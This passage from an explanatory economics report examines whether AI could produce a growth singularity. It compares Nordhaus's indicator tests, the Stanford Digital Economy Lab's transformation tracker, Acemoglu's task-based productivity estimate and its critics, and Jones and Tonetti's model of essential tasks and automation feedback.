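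It dropped σ because up-to-date estimates are hard to maintain and interpret. It also left out hidden productivity gains because nobody regularly publishes figures for what official accounts miss, though it plans to add a measure later. It dropped the ratio of capital to output because it is unclear which way the ratio would move. Machines might at first accumulate faster than output grows, raising the ratio, but once capital drives growth, each unit would produce more and more, and the ratio would fall. Nordhaus's negative result on this test is therefore weak evidence against a singularity.

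Interest rates raise a similar problem. The lab expects them to rise before and during a transformation, because capital would earn more and because people who expect to be rich see less reason to save. Nordhaus wrote that rates would fall to zero, but his own equations support the lab's view, since the output from an extra unit of capital keeps growing when σ is above 1.

| Evidence of transformation, 1 July 2026 | Indicators |
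|---|---|
| Strong | Capital share of income; software and R&D as a share of private business assets |
| Mild | Ten-year real interest rate; information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, TFP, labour productivity and energy consumption; network-adjusted capital share in electronics; highest network-adjusted capital share in any industry |
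| Contradictory | None |

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) gave a similar count for May, with seven indicators neutral, three mild and two strong. The lab sees no decisive evidence of transformation.

To rate an indicator, the lab compares it with simulated histories. It first fits a straight-line trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and measures how the indicator fluctuates around that trend. It then generates artificial histories with the same trend and similar fluctuations, and fits a new trend to each one to allow for uncertainty about the original. From each new trend it simulates the years after 2019, holding the trend flat at its 2010 level. If the latest one-year average of the real data falls in the top 5 percent of these simulated values, the lab counts it as strong evidence. It counts the next 15 percent as mild evidence and the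 bottom 20 percent as contradictory.

The 2010 baseline is a deliberate choice that lets long-running trends count toward a rating. If a share has risen by 0.2 percentage points a year since 2010 and normally fluctuates by about one point, it will be more than three points above the baseline by 2026, so it can earn a strong rating without any acceleration. Both strong ratings are for series that are continuing their historical upward trends, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. As the capital share has risen, workers' share of income has fallen, and it reached a record low before the AI boom had really begun, Roytburg (2026) reported in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*.

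Even if nothing had changed since 2010, about 2.4 of the 12 indicators would be rated mild or strong by chance on average, and another 2.4 contradictory. In the July reading, six are mild or strong and none are contradictory. Chance would not normally produce this result if the indicators were independent, but several share data and tend to move together.

### Capital's share along the supply chain

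A factory with hardly any workers can still depend on many people through its suppliers. The network-adjusted capital share accounts for this by measuring how much of each dollar spent on a product becomes income for capital anywhere along the supply chain.

A factory that sells a robot for $100 might pay $4 in wages, spend $60 on parts and have $36 left as income from its buildings and machines. Capital earns $36 of the $40 of value the factory adds, so the factory's own capital share is 90 percent. If the parts makers buy nothing from other firms and spend half their revenue on wages, the $60 splits into $30 for workers and $30 for capital. Across the whole supply chain, capital then receives $66 and workers receive $34, so the network-adjusted capital share is 66 percent. Automating the factory's remaining jobs would raise that share to 70 percent, while automating the parts makers' jobs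 would raise it to 96 percent.

Real supply chains have many more layers and often loop back on themselves, because chips go into the machines that make chips. The general formula is

N = k + a₁·N₁ + a₂·N₂ + …

For each dollar of the producer's sales, k is its own capital income and a₁ is its spending on the first supplier's product. N₁ is that product's network-adjusted share. Economists can take the spending figures from an input-output table and solve the equations for all industries together.

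At a share of 100 percent, capital would reproduce itself with no paid human work anywhere in the supply chain. Estimating how fast such a loop could grow requires a separate input-output calculation. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab finds that the share in electronics is flat or falling slightly, and that the highest share in any industry is below its peak from earlier this century. The rise in the overall capital share therefore does not seem to reflect electronics makers and their suppliers getting closer to a self-reproducing loop. The share in electronics can also rise without any automation, because national accounts usually count profits as capital income, so a chip company can push it up by raising prices.

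### Investment, prices, jobs and productivity in 2026

Staff at the US Federal Reserve Board looked for AI's effects in a wider range of data in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). They completed most of the analysis in June and published it in November. They found the clearest effects in investment, where spending on data centres and their equipment has risen sharply. The boom has raised the prices of inputs such as memory chips. Software prices have also risen, and together these increases were large enough to add to headline inflation.

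AI use is growing quickly, but most firms use it lightly or not at all. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy*, reports from Census Bureau data that about 18 percent of US firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed executives at US firms and found widespread but shallow use. The executives believed AI had raised productivity more than measurements showed.

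Carollo and colleagues describe the effects on jobs as small and mixed, with some signs of change among workers early in their careers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab found the same pattern in payroll records from 25,000 firms, which employed 4.6 million workers with known occupations in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Since then, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has fallen by 3.8 percent a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by 2 percent a year in the least exposed. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed occupations has still grown by 1.1 percent a year. Researchers disagree about the cause, and one study finds that remote work can explain the decline in junior hiring.

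Productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but Federal Reserve staff think most of the increase predates generative AI. Alex Imas, who with Moll doubts that growth will reach double digits, is more inclined to credit AI. He wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* in March 2026 that a large upward revision to the official data was starting to show AI's effect. They disagree about modest changes in productivity growth, and neither side describes anything close to 20 percent. For now, the boom is mainly visible in what companies are spending to build AI.

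### What the indicators can miss

The Stanford lab chose measures of economic impact over more speculative leading indicators, so most of its series will move only after a transformation has begun. In *The AI Moment?*, a February speech, San Francisco Federal Reserve president Daly (2026) called for a search for early indicators because transformations take time.

Philip Trammell, who works on the Tracker, thinks AI's effects could arrive late and suddenly. In an interview with Epoch AI, he recalled that Pamela Mishkin of OpenAI once had to email him about a subject and then discuss it with him on a video call. Writing the email herself was quicker than using a language model, because she would have had to learn the model's wording before the call. AI would have saved her no time until it could do both tasks, at which point it would have replaced all of the work. If many jobs are like this,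 productivity may stay flat while AI improves and then jump. Jones and Tonetti also find, in their model of essential tasks, that very different futures can look alike for decades.

Ordinary fluctuations add to the delay. If TFP growth averages 1 percent a year and falls within 1.5 points of that in two years out of three, it would have to reach about 2.3 percent for a mild rating on the Tracker and 3.5 percent for a strong one. TFP growth could double to 2 percent, a historic improvement, and the rating would still be neutral. The Tracker would easily detect growth of 20 percent, but it might miss the early years of a slow acceleration. Interest rates are somewhat high, and they could give earlier warning because they respond to expectations, but they also respond to inflation policy and government borrowing.

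A separate objection is that real GDP may measure the wrong thing. It combines the growth of different products, giving more weight to those people spend more on. A product has no weight before it exists, so the statistics can miss much of the benefit of its arrival. An existing product also loses weight if its price falls faster than people buy more of it. Khanna (2026) reports in *Now you see it, now you don’t* that the Nobel laureate Michael Spence thinks the largest economic transformation in history may barely show up in the statistics.

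Trammell goes further and argues in the Epoch AI interview that real GDP is not a quantity at all. He imagines an economy like that of the Mongol Golden Horde, in which horses are the only product. A natural index of consumption doubles whenever the number of horses doubles, so it grows without limit as horses are added. Yet people might prefer the finite things a middle-class American consumes to any number of horses, in which case no index of this kind can rank the two economies correctly.

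This matters for the definition of a singularity, which depends on output growing without limit. GDP growth could be explosive yet improve people's lives only modestly if the economy just produced ever more of today's goods. Valuable new products could improve lives enormously even while measured GDP grew slowly. The error in measured growth seems small for past technology. Nordhaus cites an estimate that adding mobile phones to price statistics late understated growth in telecommunications services by about 2 percentage points a year for a decade. He calculates that an error of that size would lower measured growth in total consumption by only 0.05 percentage points a year.

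Some indicators largely avoid the problem. Capital's share of income and information's share of the capital stock are ratios of dollar values, so statisticians can calculate them without separating price changes from quality improvements, as Nordhaus noted in 2015. Energy use does not depend on a price index either, and a rapid expansion of factories and data centres would probably need much more energy. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab finds that energy consumption is growing at about its historical average and electricity generation only slightly faster than usual. Those figures are hard to reconcile with a physical boom on the scale of a singularity, although people could still be getting much more value from the same amount of energy.

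## Acemoglu's estimate built up from individual tasks

Whereas Nordhaus looked for AI's effects in economy-wide statistics, Daron Acemoglu of MIT started from estimates of which tasks AI can help with and how much it saves on each. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he calculated that AI would raise TFP by at most 0.66 percent over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Goldman Sachs had forecast that AI would add 1.5 points a year to US productivity growth. Other economists have since put different numbers into Acemoglu's formula and found gains ten times as large.

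### Hulten's theorem

The formula comes from a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. For small changes in technology, the gain to the whole economy is each affected task's share of output times the cost saving in that task, added up over all tasks:

TFP gain = χ₁·π₁ + χ₂·π₂ + …

Here χ₁ is the first task's share of GDP and π₁ is the fraction by which AI cuts the task's cost. If kneading accounts for 10 percent of a bakery's costs and a new mixer makes kneading 20 percent cheaper, the bakery's total costs fall by 2 percent.

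The elasticity of substitution, σ, does not appear in the formula, although Nordhaus's results depended almost entirely on it. When kneading becomes cheaper, the baker may move some staff to other work or change what the shop sells. But a well-run bakery already uses its staff where they are worth most, so small adjustments gain almost nothing. These adjustments matter only when the change in cost is large. The theorem also assumes constant returns to scale and competitive markets, where prices reflect what each task is worth.

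### Acemoglu's four factors

The first factor is the share of tasks exposed to AI, meaning that AI could do them or help people do them faster. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 rate 19,265 tasks from O*NET, a database of the work done in US occupations. Acemoglu counted a task only if AI could affect more than half of the activities in it. After weighting occupations by their total wages, he found that 20 percent of US work was exposed.

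Only some of that work will be worth automating with AI. Maja Svanberg and colleagues found that automation would be cost-effective for 23 percent of the tasks exposed to computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. Acemoglu had no better figure, so he applied this one to every kind of AI, which leaves tasks that make up 4.6 percent of output as worth automating.

The third factor is the labour cost that AI saves. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang found that ChatGPT cut the time for professional writing tasks by 40 percent. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that an AI assistant made customer service staff about 14 percent faster. Acemoglu used the average, 27 percent. He left out an experiment in which programmers finished 56 percent faster, because it tested one narrow task that suited the software unusually well.

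Since tasks also use capital, he multiplied the saving by labour's share of costs in the exposed industries, 53.5 percent. The full calculation is

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066.

Out of every $100 of output, $20 comes from tasks exposed to AI, and AI is worth using for $4.60 of that. Labour accounts for $2.46 of the $4.60, and AI saves 27 percent of that labour cost, or 66 cents.

Acemoglu then lowered the estimate, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn, such as writing standard code, where success is easy to measure. Harder tasks, such as diagnosing a persistent cough, depend on context, and often nobody records whether the diagnosis was right, so an AI mostly learns to do what the average doctor does. He classified about 27 percent of the exposed work as hard and guessed that AI would save 7 percent of the labour cost of that work. This reduces the ten-year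 TFP gain to 0.53 percent. He estimated that GDP would rise by more, between 0.93 and 1.56 percent over the decade, because higher productivity also encourages investment.

### Different inputs, different answers

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in *AI and Growth* (2024) and got 0.68 points a year:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068 over ten years.

The exposure figure makes the largest difference. It comes from Carlo Pizzinelli and colleagues, who rated the abilities that jobs require instead of individual tasks and found about 60 percent of US work exposed. This is a looser standard, since a job can draw on abilities that AI has even if AI can't do most of its tasks.

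Their objection to the 23 percent figure is stronger. Svanberg and colleagues calculated it at current costs, so using it for a whole decade assumes that AI gets no cheaper. If costs fall by 22 percent a year, as one estimate for computing suggests, AI would be cost-effective in about half of the exposed tasks after ten years. Aghion and Bunel also included the programming experiment and used the gain of about 25 percent that customer service staff reached after a few months with the assistant.

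Exposure accounts for a factor of 3 in the gap between the two estimates, profitability for a factor of 2.2 and cost savings for a factor of 1.5. Aghion and Bunel got a range of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year by using the lowest and then the highest value they considered plausible for each input. They also estimated from history that AI would add 0.8 points a year if it matched the digital boom in the US around 2000, and 1.3 points if it matched electricity in Europe in the 1920s.

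In *Miracle or Myth?*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024), economists at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), applied the method to each industry separately. They estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to US TFP growth. For each industry, they multiplied a 30 percent productivity gain by the share of tasks exposed to AI and the share of firms that adopt it. Over ten years, productivity rises by 3.5 percent in an industry with 50 percent exposure and 23 percent adoption, and by 9.6 percent in one with 80 percent exposure and 40 percent adoption.

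Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (2025), did not scale the productivity gain down by labour's share. They explain that someone who finishes a task sooner also needs the computer and the office for less time. Leaving labour's share out of Acemoglu's calculation would nearly double his result.

Links between industries add to the gain. Suppose a mill sells $40 of flour to a bakery, which sells $100 of bread. If both produce 10 percent more from the same inputs, the gain is 10 percent of their combined $140 in sales, or $14 on a final output of $100. The bakery benefits from its own improvement and from cheaper flour.

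The Baumol effect works in the other direction. In slides on the same work, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2025) give the example of US computer and electronics makers, whose TFP rose by about 800 percent between 1995 and 2007. Over the same period, the industry's share of the economy fell from 2.2 to 1.7 percent, so later improvements added less to overall productivity growth.

The *Supplemental Appendix* to the OECD economists' 2026 paper shows that the loss is larger if workers stay in the industries that AI improves. Those industries then produce more than people want, so their prices have to fall further. Suppose σ between two industries' products is 0.5 and AI doubles productivity in one of them. That industry's sales fall by 29 percent relative to the other's if workers can move, and by half if they cannot.

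| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Filippucci and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | Varies by industry |
| Profitable or adopted within ten years | 23% | 50% | 23% or 40% |
| Gain in those tasks | 27% | 40% | 30% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | Not applied |
| Links between industries and Baumol effect | No | No | Yes |
| Added TFP growth per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points | 0.25 to 0.6 points |

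The published version of the OECD work, *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), covers 65 US industries and raises the upper estimate to 0.9 points a year. It finds that the Baumol effect stays small if buyers switch between products easily enough or if labour and capital can move freely between industries. Filippucci and colleagues project that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to growth in output per worker in the US and Britain, but only 0.2 to 0.8 points in Italy and Japan, where finance, software and professional services make up less of the economy.

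### When the gains are large

Hulten's theorem is a first-order approximation, so it becomes less accurate as the change gets bigger. Suppose tasks worth 5 percent of output become 20 percent more productive and workers can move freely between tasks. Output rises by about 0.9 percent if σ is 0.5 or 1, and by 1 percent if σ is 2, so ignoring σ makes little difference. If the same tasks become a thousand times more productive, output rises by 10 percent when σ is 0.5 and by 41 percent when it is 1, and becomes about 51 times as large when it is 2. Acemoglu's formula gives a rise of about 5 percent whatever σ is, because it multiplies a cost saving of almost 100 percent by the tasks' 5 percent share of output.

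For large changes, the calculation has to let the tasks' shares of output change. The OECD model does this, building on work by David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi, who studied how shocks to single industries spread when the approximation of fixed shares no longer holds.

Acemoglu's average gain of 27 percent combines two different measures from the early experiments, as Filippucci and colleagues point out. One is a 40 percent cut in the time a task takes, and the other is a 14 percent increase in the number of tasks customer service workers complete per hour. Cutting the time by 40 percent lets a worker complete 67 percent more tasks an hour. If both results are expressed as extra output, the average is about 40 percent, which raises his ten-year gain from 0.66 to about 1 percent. Across seven studies of AI at work, the same conversion raises the average gain from 37 to 57 percent.

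### Newer evidence on the inputs

Acemoglu's savings figures come from studies of early AI tools. The customer service data are from 2020 and 2021, and the writing experiment used the first public version of ChatGPT. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reran his formula with a productivity gain of 175 percent, projected from experiments with newer models on consulting, data analysis and management tasks. The result was a gain of about 20 percent over ten years, 30 times Acemoglu's estimate.

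That figure is too high for two reasons. The calculation leaves out the profitability factor, so it assumes that firms use AI for every exposed task. If they used it for only the 23 percent of exposed tasks that Acemoglu counts as profitable, the gain would be 4.6 percent. The calculation also multiplies a very large productivity gain by a fixed share of output, which is correct only if σ is 2. Acemoglu uses a σ of about 0.5 between tasks, which makes the gain just under 10 percent even if firms use AI for every exposed task.

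Estimates of exposure and adoption have risen too. A newer estimate from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, puts the exposed share of labour income at 40 percent, according to a comparison of forecasts on the blog tecunningham (2025). Filippucci and colleagues project that 30 to 60 percent of US firms will use AI in their core business by 2034, depending on whether it spreads as slowly as electricity or as fast as mobile phones.

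Combining the most favourable of these figures (40 percent exposure, 60 percent adoption and a 175 percent gain) with Acemoglu's labour share and a σ of 0.5 gives 11 percent over ten years, more than fifteen times his estimate. That is about one percentage point a year, similar to the effect of the digital boom.

Evidence from workplaces is less favourable. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) cites Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard's finding, based on Danish administrative records, that chatbots had only small effects on earnings and hours. Time saved on a task may not become extra output if the worker has nothing more valuable to do with it. The paper also notes that economists have rarely measured how quickly the gains shrink as AI moves from easy tasks to harder ones.

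Acemoglu still thinks adoption is the main obstacle. In June, Fortune (2026) reported his view that the cost of fitting AI into a business can cancel out the gains even when automation is widespread. In August he said that there was little evidence of wide adoption beyond coding and that AI needs "a lot of detailed babysitting", according to Fortune (2026). But he acknowledged that agentic AI, which carries out long pieces of work by itself, had arrived faster than he expected, in an October 2026 interview cited in *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025, since revised).

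That concession affects the size of the savings more than the speed of adoption. An assistant that saves a worker 15 minutes in every hour still needs the worker for the other 45, while an agent that finishes the job can save nearly all of the labour cost apart from checking. The larger saving can also make AI profitable in tasks where a smaller one would not cover the cost of installing it.

### New products and faster science

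Acemoglu counts only savings on work people already do. He leaves out new products and new kinds of work, though he thinks these could bring larger gains than doing existing tasks more cheaply. For example, an electrician with reliable, instant advice could repair equipment that now requires a specialist. He gives three reasons for the omission: such gains are hard to measure, AI companies focus on automation and making money from personal data, and better uses may require new institutions and regulation.

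Some new products may also do harm. Acemoglu calculates that manipulative uses of AI could add 2 percent to GDP while making people worse off by the equivalent of 0.72 percent of their consumption. He bases this calculation, which he calls very speculative, on an experiment that measured what students would pay to keep social media and what they would pay for everyone to be rid of it.

Acemoglu's omission of science matters more for long-run growth. He left it out because he thought large advances unlikely within ten years. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, contrast this with the view of the growth economist Charles Jones, who has stressed that machines able to produce ideas could remove the limits set by the number of researchers. Cheaper production raises output once, but even a modest improvement in how an economy produces knowledge can raise its growth rate for a long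 time. But Agrawal and colleagues expect experiments and clinical trials to remain bottlenecks, so their criticism does not imply that growth will accelerate soon.

Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) try to include this channel in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*. They find that software products and software research contributed half of the 2 percent average growth in US labour productivity from 2017 to 2024. That contribution covers far more than AI, and most of the period came before ChatGPT, so it shows how much software in general can matter but gives little guidance on what AI alone has added.

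In MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* (2024), Acemoglu said people could reasonably argue that he left out important things or that his numbers are too low. He was less receptive to the argument that displaced workers would add much by moving to other jobs, since such moves usually bring only small benefits. He expected AI to affect mainly office work such as summarising data and recognising patterns, which he put at about 5 percent of the economy.

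### Why the formula cannot produce a singularity

If every task were exposed to AI, AI were profitable in all of them, and it eliminated all labour costs, the first three factors in Acemoglu's formula would equal 1. The formula would then give a TFP gain equal to labour's share of costs, 53.5 percent, or 4.4 percent a year over ten years. The aggregate models produce explosive growth in this same fully automated economy. Acemoglu's formula does not, because it adds up one round of savings and doesn't let those savings fund the next round.

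The model behind the formula explicitly excludes the feedback. If machines were productive enough, using output to build more of them would make output infinite, so Acemoglu assumes they are not that productive. He also assumes that the parts of the model through which better science would raise productivity everywhere stay constant for ten years. The gain is therefore a one-time increase in the level of output. Aghion and Bunel likewise say that the extra growth in their larger estimate stops once the whole economy has adopted AI, unless AI also speeds up the production of ideas.

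Acemoglu writes that nobody can completely rule out a singularity, that there is no evidence of one so far, and that his paper does not address the possibility.

A small gain over the next ten years would not rule out a singularity either. When φ is 1 in the one-line equation for technology, growth that starts at 2 percent a year becomes infinite in year 50. But over the first ten years it averages only 0.23 percentage points above the starting rate, slightly less than the OECD's lowest estimate for AI.

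## Jones and Tonetti's model of essential tasks

Acemoglu's formula adds up only one round of savings. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford University, also start from tasks, but in their model higher output pays for research, which produces better machines that take over more tasks. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), they first measure how much automation has contributed to US growth, then use the results to simulate the future. Growth accelerates for decades in all their simulations, but if AI continues the historical pattern, growth takes about 60 years to rise from 2 to 3 percent a year.

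The paper is a draft, and its numbers have changed between versions. Unless otherwise dated, the numbers below are from version 0.4 (29 March 2026).

### Tasks as weak links

Output depends on a fixed set of tasks, all of them essential:

Y = Z·(α₁·Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + α₂·Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Y₁ is how much of the first task gets done, α₁ is the task's importance, and Z covers other sources of productivity, such as better product quality. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, which makes the exponent (σ−1)/σ about −2.3. Because the exponent is negative, a task done in huge quantities adds almost nothing to the sum, while a scarce task adds a large term, which lowers output. A bakery that can make unlimited bread still serves only 40 customers an hour if its one cashier can't serve more.

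Either machines or people can do each task:

Y₁ = m₁·K₁ + h₁·L₁

K₁ and L₁ are the machines and workers assigned to the task, and m₁ and h₁ are the amounts that each machine and each worker gets done. Machines are perfect substitutes for workers within a task, but tasks are poor substitutes for one another.

A firm automates the task once m₁/r is at least h₁/w, where r is the cost of a machine and w is the wage. Suppose a clerk earns $30 an hour and processes 60 invoices an hour, so each invoice costs 50 cents. A machine that costs $10 an hour and processes 15 invoices is too expensive, at 67 cents each. If a better machine processes 20 for the same $10, each invoice costs 50 cents and the firm switches.

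The switch saves nothing on the day it happens. But if the machine then improves by 5 percent a year, an invoice costs 31 cents ten years later, compared with 50 cents for a clerk whose speed and wage have not changed. Automation saves money over time because it moves tasks from people to machines, which improve faster.

The set of tasks in the model never grows. Farmers, for example, have always had to till the soil, and new technology changes how they do it, from hand tools to an ox and plough to a GPS-guided tractor. Jones and Tonetti also tried a version in which inventors create new goods with new tasks, but set it aside because it was much more complicated and made many of the same predictions.

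### What automation added to past growth

In the model, TFP growth has two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + capital share × (machine improvement − human improvement)

The baseline is the rate at which people get better at their tasks plus any other TFP growth. Official statistics provide TFP growth and the capital share. To separate the remaining terms, Jones and Tonetti need to know how fast machines have been taking over tasks.

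When machines take over some tasks, the same number of workers can concentrate on the rest, which makes labour more productive. With σ at 0.3, automating 1 percent of the tasks people still do raises labour's effective productivity by 1/(1 − σ), or 1.43 percent. In US private business, machines took over 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year between 1950 and 2023, which alone would have raised labour's effective productivity by 2.4 percent a year. It actually grew by 2.3 percent a year, leaving a baseline of about −0.1 percent. Since TFP still grew by 1.2 percent a year and capital's share averaged 35 percent, machines must have improved at least 3.6 points a year faster than people.

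A baseline near zero is more plausible than it sounds because official TFP figures already exclude gains from education. Jones and Tonetti think a graduate today would probably not be much better than a graduate in 1950 at writing essays or inverting matrices without a computer.

The estimate is a minimum because Jones and Tonetti assume that newly automated tasks use at least as much labour as the average task still done by people. They defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that work people find hard is often easy for machines, and vice versa. Arithmetic, for example, took clerks a lot of time but was easy to automate.

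No official statistics measure what fraction of tasks machines perform, so Jones and Tonetti asked Deep Research, a version of ChatGPT that searches for and compiles sources, to estimate it. For each sector, it listed 100 or more essential tasks that people could in principle do, such as assembling an engine or attaching a tyre. It then estimated how far machines had taken over each task in each decade. For private business, the average estimate rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023.

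The last column below shows how much TFP growth each sector would have lost if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after the first year.

| Sector | Period | TFP growth per year | Remaining human tasks automated per year | Machines' lead over people (minimum) | TFP growth lost (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950–2023 | 1.2% | 1.7% | 3.6 points | 87% |
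| Agriculture | 1950–2021 | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2 points | 28% |
| Computers and electronics | 1987–2017 | 12.8% | 4.2% | 9.5 points | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987–2017 | 1.7% | 2.4% | 5.5 points | 57% |
| Retail trade | 1987–2017 | 1.7% | 1.6% | 8.5 points | 50% |
| Software and publishing | 1987–2017 | 1.8% | 3.2% | 3.8 points | 50% |

At these growth rates, TFP in private business rose about 2.4-fold between 1950 and 2023. Without further automation, it would have risen by at most about 12 percent. Machines would have become extremely good at the third of tasks they already did in 1950, making those tasks so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen from 35 percent to almost nothing by 2023. Its actual share in 2023 was 42 percent. Further improvements in machines would then hardly have mattered. The lost growth is larger for private business than for most single sectors partly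 because the calculations for those sectors start in 1987, which leaves less time for the loss to build up. The calculation assumes that machines would have improved just as fast with fewer uses for them, which is doubtful because companies would have had less reason to improve them.

These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If the true automation rate is half ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum lead of machines over people drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1 in private business, and to −1 in software. Machines may still have improved much faster than people, but the data would no longer show it. The January version of the paper put the lead at 5 points or more and the lost growth at essentially 100 percent, and in it Jones and Tonetti called their use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. They plan to repeat the exercise many times to measure its error.

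The choice of σ matters less for the historical results. If σ is 0.1, private business would have lost at least 57 percent of its TFP growth between 1950 and 2023. If σ is 0.5, it would have lost 134 percent, so TFP would have fallen.

### Infinitely productive machines

The production function also shows how much the economy would gain if machines became infinitely productive at some of its tasks. Let s be the share of income that those tasks receive. In this model, a group's income share equals its share of the sum inside the brackets. As the group's output goes to infinity, its terms fall to zero and the sum shrinks to 1 − s of its former size. Output is proportional to that sum raised to the power σ/(σ−1), so output is multiplied by

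(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

When s is small, the gain is roughly s·σ/(1 − σ). At a σ of 0.5, it is about equal to the share itself.

| σ | Software (2% of GDP) | A third of GDP | Half of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.5% | +11% | +19% |
| 0.3 | +0.9% | +19% | +35% |
| 0.5 | +2% | +50% | +100% |
| 0.75 | +6% | 3.4 times | 8 times |
| 0.9 | +20% | 38 times | 512 times |
| 1 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

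A third of GDP is Jones and Tonetti's rough figure for cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely at a computer. Workers receive about two thirds of GDP, and they assume that half of this pays for cognitive work. Even infinitely productive AI in all of it would raise output by only 19 percent at their preferred σ. (They print 18 percent.)

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) presents the argument for general readers, and its final version appeared in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in summer 2026. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), it includes a calculation in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, counted as half of the economy's inputs, and GDP again rises by 19 percent. The formula gives this result when σ is 0.2, because the lower σ happens to offset the larger share of automated work.

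These gains are small partly because the formula holds the output of every other task fixed, ignoring what displaced workers could produce by moving to those tasks. At a σ of zero, it therefore gives no gain. In Erdil and Besiroglu's example, output rose 100-fold because workers also moved to the remaining tasks, but the formula would give only a tenfold gain.

The omission also matters for cognitive work. Suppose all the displaced office workers moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there. The labour available for those jobs would double, and at a σ of 0.3 output would rise by 48 percent instead of 19. Many accountants would make poor electricians, at least at first, so the actual gain would probably be in between. Either gain would happen only once, and even the larger one, spread over 20 years, would add only about 2 percentage points to annual growth.

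### The feedback from automation to ideas

To study growth over time, Jones and Tonetti add research:

dQ/dt = q·R/Q²

The growth rate of ideas is q·R/Q³, where Q is the stock of ideas, R is research spending and q is a constant. Research spending therefore has to grow by 3 percent a year to keep ideas growing by 1 percent a year, which is nearly the same difficulty as in Erdil and Besiroglu's work. Research receives a fixed share of output and uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so automating production also automates research.

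New ideas make machines better at every task they can do, so they become cheaper than people at more tasks. The strength of this effect depends on the calibration. In the slow calibration, based on private business since 1950, a 1 percent increase in ideas makes machines 4.13 percent more productive. In the fast calibration, machines throughout the economy improve as they have in the computer industry, and the same increase makes them 9.96 percent more productive. It makes people 0.5 percent more productive in both calibrations.

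Whether growth explodes depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ:

Φ = ⅓·(0.5 + θ·s/(1 − s))

θ is 4.13 or 9.96, and s is capital's long-run share of income, which is about 36 percent in both calibrations. Φ measures how much of an increase in ideas comes back as further ideas. In the slow calibration, 1 percent more ideas eventually raises output by 2.86 percent, including the effect of investing in more machines. Research spending rises by the same 2.86 percent, which produces another 0.95 percent more ideas. The next round brings 0.91 percent, and the rounds keep shrinking. In the fast calibration, Φ is 2.06, so each round is about twice as large as the one before and output becomes infinite at a finite date.

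If Φ is below 1, the feedback cannot sustain growth by itself, and long-run growth depends on the population. Output per person then grows at

n·Φ/(1 − Φ),

where n is population growth. With n at 1 percent and Φ at 0.95, this is 19 percent a year, far above any historical rate in the US. But the economy approaches it extremely slowly.

The slow calibration is also very close to the threshold of Φ = 1. Long-run growth would be 9 percent if Φ were 0.9 and 99 percent if it were 0.99. If the other numbers stayed the same, a long-run capital share above about 38 percent would push Φ past 1, and capital's share in the 2023 data was 42 percent. The slow calibration is therefore weak evidence that a singularity cannot happen. Its more reliable result is that any acceleration would take a long time.

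### The last tasks and the growth paths

Past data cannot show whether machines will ever take over the last tasks, so Jones and Tonetti simulate three cases. In the full automation case, machines eventually do everything, capital receives all income, and growth explodes even in the slow calibration. In the incomplete automation case, people keep 3 percent of tasks forever. Jones and Tonetti suggest that running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night are likely to remain human work for decades. As the automated tasks become cheap, income shifts to workers, and growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve.

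In the baseline case, the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Capital's share of income stays near its current level, as it did in Aghion and colleagues' simulation. The value of Φ determines whether growth explodes.

| Baseline growth in output per person | 2020 | 2030 | 2040 | 2060 | 2080 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow calibration, March 2026 | 2.0% | – | 2.2% | 2.5% | 2.9% |
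| Slow calibration, May 2026 | 2.0% | – | 2.3% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| Fast calibration, March 2026 | 4.2% | 6.1% | 9.6% | already infinite | |
| Fast calibration, May 2026 | 4.7% | 7.3% | 13.0% | – | – |

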